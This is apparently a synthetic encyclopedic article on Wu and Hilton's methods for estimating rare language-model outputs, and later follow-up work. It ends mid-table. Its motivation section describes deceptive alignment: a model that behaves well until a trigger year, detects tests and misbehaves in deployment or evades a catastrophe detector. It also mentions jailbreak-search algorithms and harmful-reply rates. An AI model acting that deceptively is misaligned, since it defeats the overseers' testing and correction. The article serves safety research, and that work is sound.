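# Estimating the probabilities of rare language model outputs: the work of Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton

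## Outputs too rare to sample, and the test built to study them

Low probability estimation is the task of estimating how likely a machine learning model is to produce a certain kind of output, when that output is so rare that running the model on random inputs would almost never produce it. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied the problem for language models in 2024, at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley, California. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the problem, set up a test on small models where brute force can find the correct probabilities, and compare several methods that approximate them with little compute.

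The Alignment Research Center is a non-profit that aims to align future machine learning systems with human interests. Its research is mostly theoretical, and Wu and Hilton's paper was its first empirical one. The paper studies rare outputs because training improves a model's average behaviour over the training data, and what the model does on one input in a billion barely affects that average.

### Tokens, logits and temperature

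A language model processes text as tokens, short strings of characters that are often a word or part of one. The tokens come from a fixed list, called the vocabulary, that can spell out any text. The model takes a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one.

Wu's Harvard thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), includes the work with Hilton and briefly describes how a transformer, the design behind today's language models, works. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then rewrites these vectors. In each layer, an attention block moves information between positions in the text, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron works on each position separately. Finally, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

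To turn logits into probabilities, the model applies a function called softmax. If yᵢ is the logit of token i, then

Pr[token i] = exp(yᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ/T),

where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose only three tokens exist, with logits 5, 4 and 2. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 70%, 26% and 4%. At T = 0.5 they are about 88%, 12% and 0.2%. As T falls towards 0 the top token takes everything, so at temperature 0 the model simply outputs the token with the highest logit. The same input then always gives the same output, and the only chance left in the system is in which input arrives.

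### The problem and why sampling fails

The general problem has three ingredients: a model M that turns an input x into an output M(x), a distribution D from which inputs are drawn at random, and a test C that takes an output and returns 1 if the output has the property of interest and 0 if it does not. All three need exact definitions. The task is to estimate

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] for x drawn from D,

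without spending too much computation, even when the answer is tiny. A model that makes random choices of its own fits the same frame, because one can count its random bits as part of the input.

The obvious method is naive sampling, which means drawing n inputs, running the model on each, and using the fraction that produced the event as the estimate. If the true probability is p, the estimate's typical relative error is about 1/√(np). Reducing that error to 10% takes about 100/p samples, or a trillion runs of the model when p = 10⁻¹⁰.

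With far fewer samples, the method almost always returns zero. If n = 65,536 and p is 10⁻¹⁰, the chance that no sample shows the event is 99.9993%. If p is 10⁻²⁰, the chance is even closer to 100%. The two estimates will almost certainly be the same, although one event is ten billion times as likely as the other. Seeing no events does put an upper bound on p of roughly 3/n with 95% confidence (here about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵), but it gives almost no information about where p lies below that bound.

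Wu and Hilton study a special case in which the output is a single token at temperature 0. They fix a target token t and ask for

Pr[M(x) = t] for x drawn from D.

This is the probability that the logit of t beats the logit of every other token in the vocabulary.

### Why such small numbers matter

In *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post that accompanied the paper, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives three reasons for caring about events this rare.

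One is the volume of use. A deployed model receives far more inputs than it did in training, so training cannot push the probability of a behaviour low enough if even one occurrence would be unacceptable. At a billion queries a day, an event with probability 10⁻⁹ per query happens about once a day. Real traffic is already higher. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts ChatGPT at about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, when it had some 700 million weekly users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users. Even at the 2025 level, keeping the chance of any occurrence in a year below 1% would require a probability per message of about 10⁻¹⁴. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, starts from the same observation that rare worst-case behaviours will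 occur at billions of queries a day.

This argument applies only to harms that must never happen. The Alignment Research Center's earlier theory post, *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, uses "catastrophic" only for such harms. Destroying all life on Earth would count. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian would be undesirable but not catastrophic in this sense, and ordinary statistics from normal use are very useful for harms of that kind.

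In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton's first reason for estimating the probabilities of rare outputs is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs of training and those of deployment. An input that is one in a billion under the training distribution may be common later. Users can cause this shift on purpose with "jailbreaks", prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. It can also happen unintentionally. Several different goals may perform equally well on the training data, and which of them the model learned becomes visible only when the inputs change. An estimate of a rare behaviour's probability would at least reveal that some inputs trigger it. But the estimate applies only to the distribution D used to compute it, and a member of Hilton's audience asked why a probability under ordinary inputs should tell us much about an adversary's inputs. Hilton answered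 that anyone who trains a model against bad behaviour has to imagine plausible situations in which it might occur, and that this approach is no exception. That seems fair, though it means the estimate's usefulness depends heavily on the choice of D.

Deceptive alignment, the kind of distribution shift that worries ARC most, occurs when a system with harmful aims behaves well during training so that it can pursue those aims afterwards. Hilton gives the example of a model that checks every input for signs of the current year, behaves perfectly if the year is before 2032, and otherwise does something quite different. Testers could give it newspaper articles with altered dates, but a capable model may well detect the inconsistencies and infer that it is being tested.

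The hope is that no such system would judge its situation correctly every time. It would occasionally mistake a test for a real situation, which would give it a higher probability of catastrophic behaviour than a harmless model has, since a catastrophic action is too complicated for a harmless model to take by accident. An estimator could expose this difference without being accurate, as long as it detected that the model deliberately acts catastrophically under some conditions.

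A footnote in the theory post adds a version in which the system doesn't need to tell training from deployment. Deployment usually lasts much longer than training, so a system that misbehaves at a constant, very low rate could do so only in deployment. Suppose training uses a billion inputs, deployment uses a trillion, and the model misbehaves on one input in a hundred billion. The chance of seeing any misbehavior in training is about 1%, but about ten cases would be expected in deployment.

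ARC accepts that the argument does not cover every deceptive system. One might misbehave only on a particular input that the testers do not know about or cannot construct, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the system predicts somebody will solve one day. If D gives that input zero probability, even a perfect estimate under D will be zero. The case for the method therefore depends on finding distributions that give the dangerous inputs some probability, however small.

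### Catastrophe detectors

In the scenarios that motivate the work, the test C is a catastrophe detector: a function that takes an action proposed by an AI system and returns 1 if carrying it out would lead to large-scale harm. The theory post describes a powerful engineering assistant that receives a project description and suggests what to do. Its owners could use the detector while training the assistant, but running it on every suggestion afterwards would cost too much. Blocking a suggestion might also be dangerous if the situation is urgent and no safe fallback exists. The owners would therefore like to know in advance how often the detector would fire.

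The detector can be a neural network. By default, ARC imagines a weaker AI system that people trust and give every advantage they can, which includes more time to think, permission to question the stronger system about each part of its plan, the ability to run experiments, and a rule to flag whatever it does not understand. Chaining the stronger system and the detector gives one large network with a yes-or-no output, so a vague question like "how likely is a disaster?" can become a formal one. The post on the paper contains a similar suggestion, which is to define "the model writes buggy code" as the event that GPT-4, when shown the code and asked whether it contains bugs, ends its answer with "YES".

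Nobody yet knows how to build a good enough detector. It would need a reasonable chance of catching any given catastrophe, and a useful assistant would have to be able to avoid setting it off. ARC describes how either requirement could fail. If some catastrophic actions are entirely beyond the weaker system's understanding, and the stronger system knows which, a deceptive model could take those actions and still look harmless. A small chance of detection would be less of a problem, because the deceptive model would still score above the harmless one. The second requirement could fail if some harmless actions set off the detector, much as odd patterns fool image classifiers. If these false alarms outnumbered the times the detector caught the deceptive model, they would hide the difference between the two models. ARC has not made better detectors a priority, since it thinks the estimation methods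 are more likely to fail. That may be a reasonable way to divide the work, but any real use of an estimate would still be subject to the detector's faults.

### The test

Wu and Hilton's experiment studies the estimation problem without the detector. It replaces the catastrophe with a simpler event, in which the model outputs one particular token, chosen at random. Hilton's example in the talk is "tree". A computer can check for this token instantly and without error, so any mistake in the final number comes from the estimation.

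The models are three transformers with one, two and four layers. Each represents a token with 512 numbers and has a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. They are tiny next to modern systems, which can have more than a hundred layers, so running them billions of times is feasible.

All eight input distributions draw the token at each position independently of the others. The inputs therefore have almost no grammar or meaning, but one of the methods requires independence and another is much easier to run with it. Wu lists all eight with samples. "Hex" produces strings of hexadecimal characters (the digits and the letters a to f), with each token weighted by how often it appears in long random hexadecimal strings. "Caps" starts with *He screamed: "* or *She screamed: "* and continues with random capital letters and punctuation. "Icl", for in-context learning, is the most structured. It goes through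 the letters of "ARC THEORY" in the pattern "A for American R for Return C for crack", with a random word for each letter, and ends with one more random letter and the word "for".

While developing their methods, Wu and Hilton tested them only on "hex" and three distributions built from Python code tokens. They held back the other four, which draw on English and Spanish text, until the methods were final. The results were qualitatively the same on both sets, which is decent evidence that they had not tuned the methods to quirks of the first four.

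For each of the 24 combinations of eight distributions and three models, Wu and Hilton measured the ground-truth probabilities by running the model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs and counting how often each token came out on top. The same inputs served for every token. They then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with a measured probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The methods had to estimate the targets' probabilities using about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model, or one for every 65,536 used to measure the ground truth.

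Wu and Hilton compared four methods. Two use importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the target token and corrects the estimate for the bias this search introduces. The other two use activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal values or its logits and estimates the probability from that distribution's tail.

The target probabilities range from about 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻⁵, because naive sampling begins to work within the budget above that range, and even 4.3 billion samples are too few to establish the true probability below it.

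A token with probability 10⁻⁹ should appear about 4.3 times in the ground-truth run. Counts of rare events typically vary by about the square root of their expected value, here about 2.1, so the ground-truth estimate of this token's probability is uncertain by roughly half. For a token with probability 10⁻⁵, the expected count is about 43,000 and the uncertainty is only about half a percent.

### Keeping score

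A scoring rule for this test has to care about ratios. If the truth is 10⁻⁸ and a method answers 10⁻⁶, the difference is about a millionth and ordinary squared error would barely register it, yet the answer is wrong by a factor of a hundred. Wu and Hilton use the Itakura–Saito loss. With p for the true probability and q for the estimate, it is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is zero when the estimate is exactly right and depends only on the ratio of the two numbers. It treats errors in the two directions very differently:

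| Size of the error | Loss if the estimate is too low | Loss if the estimate is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Factor of 10 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| Factor of 100 | 94 | 3.6 |

For an application in safety this lopsidedness is welcome, since an estimate that is too low hides a danger. The reasons ARC gives are that the loss is sensitive to small probabilities and is a proper scoring rule, one that rewards honest estimates. If a forecaster is unsure of p, the expected loss is smallest when q equals the average of the values p might take. (A footnote in ARC's post swaps the letters, with p for the estimate and q for the truth. Read literally, that would reverse the two columns of the table, and the average would no longer be the best answer.)

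The same property limits the effect of noise in the ground truth. The loss depends on p only through p/q and a term that does not involve q, so random error in the measured p adds the same amount, on average, to every method's loss. For the rarest outputs that amount is about 0.1, too little to matter when estimates are off by a factor of ten.

The loss has one awkward feature. If a method answers 0, which several of them often do, the loss is infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore pass each raw estimate x through a correction of the form

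ax^c + b

before scoring it. The constant b keeps the result above zero, a rescales it, and c stretches or squeezes the estimates on a logarithmic scale. They choose the three constants to make the loss small, which would flatter a method if the same tokens served for both fitting and scoring. So they score by leave-one-out cross-validation: to score one token, they fit the constants on the others and apply the result to the one left out.

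After the correction is fitted, a method that returns 0 for every token gives them all the same estimate, b, so Wu and Hilton use the best constant guess to represent naive sampling. This slightly understates how well naive sampling does on the most likely tokens in the range. A token with probability 10⁻⁵ has about a 48% chance of appearing at least once in 65,536 samples, and a constant guess doesn't use whether it appeared. The chance falls to about 6% at 10⁻⁶ and is negligible at 10⁻⁹. The understatement is small overall, because only about 6% of the targets would appear in the samples if they were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

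A more serious worry is that Wu and Hilton fit the correction's a, b and c using the measured probabilities of the other target tokens, each of which took billions of samples to obtain. Somebody estimating the chance of a real catastrophe would have no comparable events with known probabilities. If a method's raw estimates are consistently a hundred times too low, the fit can correct them in the test and the method will score well, but a real user would have only the raw estimate. The scores therefore measure how well a method distinguishes likelier tokens from less likely ones after calibration, and they are much weaker evidence of whether its raw estimates are accurate.

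## Importance sampling: searching for inputs that produce the output

Importance sampling, a standard statistical method, draws inputs from a distribution that makes the target token common, then corrects for the change. With a language model, the hard part is choosing the new distribution, and Wu and Hilton tried two ways to do this.

### The reweighting identity

Let p(x) be the probability of input x under the original distribution D, q(x) its probability under the new one, and P the probability that the model outputs the target token t. Write 1[M(x) = t] for a quantity that equals 1 if x produces t and 0 if it does not. By definition

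P = Σ p(x) · 1[M(x) = t],

where the sum runs over all inputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

P = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · 1[M(x) = t].

This is an average over inputs drawn from q. Importance sampling estimates it by drawing n inputs from q, giving each input x that produces t the weight p(x)/q(x) and every other input zero, and taking the mean. The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, provided q can produce every input that produces t and has nonzero probability under D.

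Suppose the model outputs t exactly when one particular token is in one position and another particular token is in a second position. Under D, each has probability 10⁻³, independently, so P = 10⁻⁶. If we raise both probabilities to 1/2 and leave the other positions alone, a quarter of the samples produce t, each with weight (10⁻³ ÷ ½)² = 4 × 10⁻⁶. The expected estimate is ¼ × 4 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶, which equals P. In a hundred samples, about 25 will produce t, with a standard deviation of 4.3, so the relative error is about 17%. Naive sampling needs about 33 million samples to get the same relative error.

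Raising both probabilities to 1 would be better still. Every sample would then hit with weight exactly 10⁻⁶, and the estimate would have no error at all. In general the ideal q is D restricted to the inputs that produce t, but nobody can write that distribution down without already knowing P. What one can aim for, as Hilton puts it in the talk, is to raise the probability of all the positive inputs by about the same factor. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that shows why the evenness matters. If r is the share of samples from q that hit, the squared relative error of the estimate is

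(1/n) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r],

where χ² measures how unevenly q covers the hits. In the example r = 1/4 and χ² = 0, so the formula gives 3/n.

Uneven coverage is dangerous because it is hard to notice. Suppose t can arise by two unrelated routes, each with probability 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the search finds only one of them. Let q draw half its samples from that route and the other half from D. Almost every run of a hundred samples will then give an estimate of about 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the true probability, with a small spread that makes it look reliable. About one run in 40,000 will include an input from the other route, where the weight is 2 instead of about a millionth, and give an estimate of roughly 0.02. The method is still unbiased, but only because these rare, very large overestimates balance the many underestimates.

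### ITGIS: a new probability for each token

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the input positions independent but changes how likely each token is at each position. To do this, it needs a score for how much a given token at a given position raises the logit of t.

Trying every token in every position would take over a million runs of the model, so ITGIS uses the gradient instead. It represents the input as a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each position and a column for each token in the vocabulary. A single backward pass gives the gradient of the target logit with respect to this table. For every entry, the gradient estimates how the logit would change if that token were in that position. The estimate is linear, so it treats the effect of each swap as a fixed amount that adds to the effects of the others.

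Let sᵢ(v) be this gradient for token v at position i, averaged over inputs. The new distribution at position i is

qᵢ(v) ∝ pᵢ(v) · exp(sᵢ(v)/T),

where pᵢ is the original distribution at that position and T is a temperature (unrelated to the one in the model's softmax). At T = 1, a token that scores 2 points higher than another gains a factor of about 7.4 over it. A high T leaves q close to the original, and a low T concentrates it on the best-scoring tokens. For a given set of scores, this form is the best compromise between a high average score and a small departure from p, with T setting the price of departing.

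The definition is circular, because the scores are averages over inputs from q, and q depends on the scores. Wu and Hilton get around this by working in batches:

1. Set all scores to zero, so that q starts out equal to the original distribution.
2. Draw 256 inputs from the current q and run the model on them, forwards and backwards.
3. Compute an importance sampling estimate of P from this batch.
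4. Average the batch's gradients and blend them with those of earlier batches, with each batch counting 0.9 times as much as the one after it.
5. Recompute q from the blended scores and return to step 2.

After 256 batches, or 65,536 samples, the method returns the average of the 256 estimates. Each batch comes from a q fixed before the draw, so every estimate is unbiased and so is their average.

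ITGIS cannot represent combinations of tokens. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* gives the example of a model whose target logit is high only when the last two input tokens are the same. Suppose a thousand tokens are equally likely in each of those positions. Each token's score is averaged over the possible tokens in the other position, so the scores are all equal and q doesn't change. Even if chance pushed q towards the same token in both positions, q would cover that matching pair well and the other 999 poorly, which is the uneven coverage described above.

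### MHIS: a guided walk through the inputs

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input at once, and the score is simply the target logit Mₜ(x):

q(x) = p(x) · exp(Mₜ(x)/T) / Z.

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This q can favour matching pairs, or any other pattern that raises the logit. But nobody can sample from it directly, because it doesn't factor into a separate distribution for each position, and computing Z exactly would mean running the model on every possible input.

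The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard tool for such cases, takes a random walk that in the long run visits each input in proportion to q. The walk starts from an ordinary random input, and each step changes at most one token:

1. Pick a position i at random.
2. Compute the gradient g of the target logit at that position.
3. Draw a replacement token v with probability proportional to pᵢ(v) · exp(g(v)/T), and call the resulting input x′.
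4. Run the model on x′ and compute the acceptance ratio
 R = [pᵢ(x′ᵢ)/pᵢ(xᵢ)] · exp((Mₜ(x′) − Mₜ(x))/T) · [φ(x|x′)/φ(x′|x)],
 where φ(x′|x) is the chance of proposing x′ from x.
5. Move to x′ with probability R, or with certainty if R is above 1. Otherwise stay at x.

The unknown Z cancels out of R. The factor with φ corrects for moves that are more likely to be proposed in one direction than in the other. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that uses gradients to search for jailbreak prompts. As in ITGIS, the gradient gives a linear approximation to the logit, but here it is used only to propose moves. The acceptance step uses the actual logit, so a poor approximation slows the sampling but does not distort the distribution.

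The early part of a walk still reflects its random starting point, so the method discards it as "burn-in". Wu and Hilton run 32 walks in parallel, discard the first 1,024 steps of each and keep the next 2,048. This produces 65,536 recorded inputs but takes 98,304 steps, 50% more than the nominal budget.

Each recorded hit gets the weight p(x)/q(x) = Z · exp(−Mₜ(x)/T). (The last line of the paper's pseudocode appears to print the inverse of this; the formula in the text is the right one.) To avoid spending further samples on Z, Wu and Hilton estimate it from the same walk as 1 divided by the average of exp(−Mₜ(x)/T). Substituting this gives

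estimate = Σ over hits of exp(−Mₜ(x)/T) ÷ Σ over all recorded inputs of exp(−Mₜ(x)/T),

which is a weighted share of hits. Being a ratio of two noisy sums, it isn't exactly unbiased, though the bias fades as the walk gets longer. The denominator is a weak point in principle. Ordinary inputs, with a low target logit, carry by far the largest weights there, and the walk is designed to avoid them. If it visits too few, the denominator comes out too small and the estimate too large. Wu and Hilton report that the choice of estimate for Z makes little difference in practice, and that most of the error comes from elsewhere.

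### How the two compare

Both methods need a value for T. Wu and Hilton tried nine values, from 0.2 to 5, separately for each model, method and input distribution, and kept the one with the lowest loss on 100 tokens with higher probabilities, between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. This tuning is fairer than the calibration fit, because a user could measure probabilities of that size by ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton think more effort on tuning T, for instance by using rarer tokens, would moderately improve the results.

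The table gives the average Itakura–Saito loss over the eight input distributions. For scale, the best constant guess scores about 2.5 to 2.6.

| Model | ITGIS | MHIS | Distributions on which MHIS has the lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 1.37 | 1.55 | 3 of 8 |
| 2 layers | 1.70 | 1.65 | 4 of 8 |
| 4 layers | 1.92 | 1.48 | 5 of 8 |

ITGIS gets steadily worse with depth, but MHIS does not. Wu and Hilton believe this is because larger models are harder to approximate by linear functions and respond more to interactions between tokens. The results on the "icl" distribution fit that explanation well. As layers are added, the loss of ITGIS rises from 0.80 to 1.64 to 2.30, while the loss of MHIS falls from 1.23 to 1.05 to 0.55. This may be because a deeper model responds to the final letter of an "icl" prompt by repeating whatever word followed that letter earlier, which makes the output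 depend on two distant tokens together.

The tuned temperatures also suggest that the scores were of little use on "hex" and "icl", the two distributions where ITGIS did worst. On the 4-layer model, the best T for ITGIS was 5 for "hex", the top of the range, and 3.34 for "icl". At temperatures this high, ITGIS mostly ignores the scores.

But "spanish" goes against the trend, since ITGIS beats MHIS on it at every depth, by 1.66 to 2.19 on the 4-layer model. On "english", MHIS does better with one layer and worse with two and four. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak because there is only one model of each depth and the results differ so much between distributions.

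The averages also hide how often ITGIS and MHIS return exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026) found this when they reran the test in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. The estimates are zero because the search never reaches an input that produces those tokens, and the calibration fit hides these zeros in the scores. Parulekar and Liu also object that a real user could not make that fit. The user would have only an estimate of zero for an event that can happen.

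### Rare inputs on larger models

In *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs*, Cao, Betancourt and colleagues tried to make MHIS faster. MHIS runs the model on every proposed step, including those the walk then rejects. Their variant first checks each proposed token with a quick gradient-based test and runs the model only on proposals that pass. On the 1-layer model, this cut the running time by 16.4% at similar accuracy. On GPT-2, a larger model that OpenAI released in 2019, both the original method and the variant badly underestimated the true probabilities. Cao and colleagues suspect that at probabilities near 10⁻⁹, 65,536 runs are too few for the walk to reach the rare region more than occasionally. The GPT-2 result comes from a workshop poster, but it is the most direct evidence on whether MHIS scales, and it is discouraging.

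Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, make more progress by choosing events that vary in severity, such as a reply of at least 20,000 tokens or one that degenerates into repetition. Their method, RareTrap, searches for prompts without reweighting them. It runs the model on 1,000 random prompts, keeps the 100 with the most severe replies, and uses random walks from those to build a new set of 1,000 prompts whose replies are all at least as severe. It repeats this until the event is common in the set, then multiplies together the shares kept in each round and the share of the final set that produces the event. For repetition in Qwen3-14B, three rounds that each kept one in ten prompts and a final share of 41% gave an estimate of 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ after 3,700 runs. Naive sampling would produce one or two hits on average in that many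 runs.

RareTrap needs only a model's replies, so it also works on commercial models. Eshra and colleagues put the chance of a 20,000-token reply at 1.3 × 10⁻² for GPT-5.4 and 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ for Claude Sonnet 4.6, both with reasoning effort set high. Their average estimates agreed with naive sampling in the four cases they checked. The prompts are 40-token strings picked by a random draw in the internal space of a small helper model, so these are not rates that users would see. Changing the helper can move an estimate by up to two orders of magnitude. The method also needs a measure of severity that rises gradually towards the event, and events such as "the model outputs this token" or "the model deletes the database" have no ready-made one.

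### Rare outputs for a fixed prompt

In all the work described so far, the randomness comes from the input. Most of the later papers instead fix the prompt and estimate how often the model produces a rare output when it samples its reply at random. At temperature 0, this probability is either 0 or 1 for any given prompt. At temperature 1, a prompt that looks safe in a single test may still produce a harmful reply once in ten thousand attempts. Getting an overall rate for a deployed model would require averaging this probability over the prompts that users send.

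Reweighting is simpler here in one respect, because a language model gives the exact probability of any reply as the product of its token probabilities. One can therefore sample replies from an altered version of the model and compute each weight exactly, without estimating Z. But the weight is also a product, so small differences between the two versions can compound. If they differ by 5% at each token, always in the same direction, the weight after 100 tokens differs from 1 by a factor of about 130.

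Angell and colleagues took this approach with five open-weight chat models and 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. They sampled from versions of the models that were more likely to comply, reweighted the replies, and compared the results with 10,000 direct samples per request. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. In 10,000 direct samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests, compared with 1.6% when it always chose the most likely token.

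Rewording a request could change the estimate by several orders of magnitude. One estimate for the model Phi-4 rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³ under the worst of 25 paraphrases. The smaller figure should not be taken literally, since 10,000 direct samples cannot confirm a probability much below 10⁻⁴. The larger estimates have some support, because direct sampling produced harmful replies sooner on the paraphrases with the highest estimates. All the estimates also depend on a second model that judges which replies are harmful, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

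Like MHIS, the method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a random walk, but over replies instead of inputs. Each step cuts the current text at some point, lets the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result. Dorman and colleagues studied how often an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories continues one fixed opening with text that is very hard to read. The walks generated about as many tokens as 4.2 million direct samples and reached readability scores far outside the range that direct sampling covered. Some of the texts with these extreme scores were one syllable repeated dozens of times, yet the model gave them a fairly high probability.

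Doubling the length of the walks changed some far-tail estimates by nearly 100%, so Dorman and colleagues trust those only to the right order of magnitude. In slides for a conference talk of the same title, Dorman (2026) reports a 10⁸-fold improvement over direct sampling, which is too large to check by direct counting.

The best-verified results at very low probabilities come from Yang and colleagues, who also sample from an altered copy of the model. Their main test event is that a given token appears anywhere in the reply. They chose it because they can get a precise reference value for its probability with little compute. At every step of an ordinary reply, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, including those it does not pick. Adding up one token's probabilities over all steps where it has not already appeared gives an unbiased estimate of the chance that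 it appears. A single reply therefore gives an estimate for every token, and the reference values for the rarest events have standard errors of about 1%.

Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma-2. For token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as naive sampling, even counting the computation needed to prepare the altered model. Individual estimates are still rough. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2, with 128 samples each, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. When Yang and colleagues ran the random-walk method of Dorman and colleagues on events with known probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, it found no hits.

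Yang and colleagues criticise the method of Angell and colleagues because its altered models depend on examples of the harmful behaviour, which are hard to find if the behaviour is rare enough. They replace the examples with a signal that measures progress towards the event. For a single token, the obvious signal is the token's own probability. For an agent that gains permissions it should not have and then deletes data, someone would have to design a signal, perhaps the probability of the delete command. If the signal overlooks one of the ways the event can happen, the altered model may almost never produce the event in that way, and the weights of the samples it does produce can still look normal.

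## Activation extrapolation: estimating without an example

Importance sampling returns zero if its search never produces the event, and for some models no practical search could. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* gives the example of a model that uses the SHA-256 hash function to scramble its input into a 256-bit string. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is computationally infeasible, but it is easy to estimate the probability of that hash as about 2⁻²⁵⁶ by assuming that the output behaves like a random string.

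Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the activations (the model's internal values) or logits from ordinary inputs, then uses the tail of that distribution to estimate the probability of a rare output. In their slides for *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton call such methods "non-constructive" because the methods don't need to produce an input that causes the event. The drawback is that the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted distribution in a region with no data.

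### GLD: a normal curve for the shortfall

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is meant as a simple baseline. For each input, it subtracts the highest logit from the target token's logit. The difference is zero when the target has the highest logit and negative otherwise. GLD measures the mean μ and standard deviation σ of this difference over 65,536 inputs, treats it as normally distributed, and calculates how often it would reach zero. If μ = −12 and σ = 2, zero is six standard deviations above the mean, and the probability is about 10⁻⁹.

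Small errors change the estimate a great deal this far into the tail. If σ were 2.4 instead of 2, zero would be only five standard deviations away and the probability would be about 290 times higher. The true distribution may also not be normal in the tail, which would be hard to detect because nearly all the samples come from the middle.

In practice, Wu and Hilton use a slightly different formula,

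exp(−(aμ/(σ + ε))² + b) + c,

and fit the constants a, b, c and ε to the measured probabilities of the target tokens. This replaces the fitted correction that the other methods get. Even with that help, GLD is barely better than a constant guess.

### QLD: recombining the parts of real samples

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) works with the vector of 512 numbers that the model multiplies by its final matrix to get the logits. It relies on a presumption of independence, which means treating two quantities as independent until somebody finds a reason to think otherwise. The steps are:

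1. Run the model on n = 65,536 random inputs and record the vector v for each.
2. Whiten the vectors. This is a linear change of coordinates, u = A⁻¹(v − μ), where μ is the mean of the samples and A is a matrix for which AAᵀ equals their covariance matrix. Afterwards every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, and the components along any two perpendicular directions are uncorrelated.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector that makes the model output the target token, and let d be its direction.
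4. Split each sample u into a part a that lies along d and a remainder b.
5. Add every a to every b, which gives n² synthetic vectors.
6. Return the share of synthetic vectors for which the target token has the highest logit.

If a and b are independent, each synthetic vector made from two different samples has the same distribution as a real one. There are 65,536² synthetic vectors (about 4.3 billion), exactly the number of inputs in the ground-truth run, so an event with probability 10⁻⁹ should produce about four hits. Wu and Hilton chose the budget so that naive sampling would almost always fail but QLD could still get a signal over the whole range. The synthetic vectors share their parts, though, so they carry less information than 4.3 billion separate inputs would.

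QLD doesn't need to check every pair, which would be slow. The model outputs the target if the target's logit is higher than each of the other 48,261, and each of these comparisons is a linear condition on the vector. The vectors that satisfy all of them form a convex region, which a straight line can enter and leave at most once. So for a given b, the values of a that produce the target form a single interval. QLD calculates the two ends of that interval, then uses binary search on a sorted list of the a values to count how many fall inside. The work grows only slightly faster than n, and running the model takes most of the time.

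QLD can also use the same 65,536 runs for all 256 target tokens, whereas ITGIS and MHIS need new runs for each. Parulekar and Liu found that QLD took 10 to 100 times less compute per token than the methods that search by sampling.

### A small example

Suppose the four samples are (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The coordinates are uncorrelated, so whitening would only rescale them. The event occurs when the two coordinates add up to at least 3. The sums are 2, 2, −2 and −2, so the event occurs in none of the samples and naive sampling estimates its probability as 0.

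Recombining the samples pairs every first coordinate with every second coordinate. The first coordinates are 2, 0, −2 and 0, and the second coordinates are 0, 2, 0 and −2. Of the 16 pairs, only the 2 from the first sample with the 2 from the second has a sum of at least 3, so the estimate is 1/16.

If the coordinates are independent and take these values with these frequencies, 1/16 is exactly right, even though the event occurs in none of the four samples. But if these four points are the only ones that ever occur, the true probability is 0. The coordinates are then uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever one of them is 2 or −2, the other is 0. Drawing more samples would not help, since the recombined estimate would converge to 1/16.

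### Why the split should be even

QLD helps most when a and b contribute about equally to the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of independent normal variables a and b with mean 0 and variance 1. The largest of n draws of either variable is about √(2 ln n). If the event needs a large a + b, QLD can pair the largest a with the largest b, even though they came from different inputs. Recombining adds nothing if the event depends on a alone, because each a then produces the event with either every b or none.

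For an event of the form wa + √(1 − w²)·b > c, where w is between 0 and 1, the probability p is roughly exp(−c²/2). Hits start to appear when (w + √(1 − w²))·√(2 ln n) reaches c. Together these give the number of samples needed:

n ≈ p^(−1/(w + √(1 − w²))²).

| The event depends on | Samples needed | For p = 10⁻⁸ | Rarest event within reach of 65,536 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| a alone | p⁻¹ | 100,000,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
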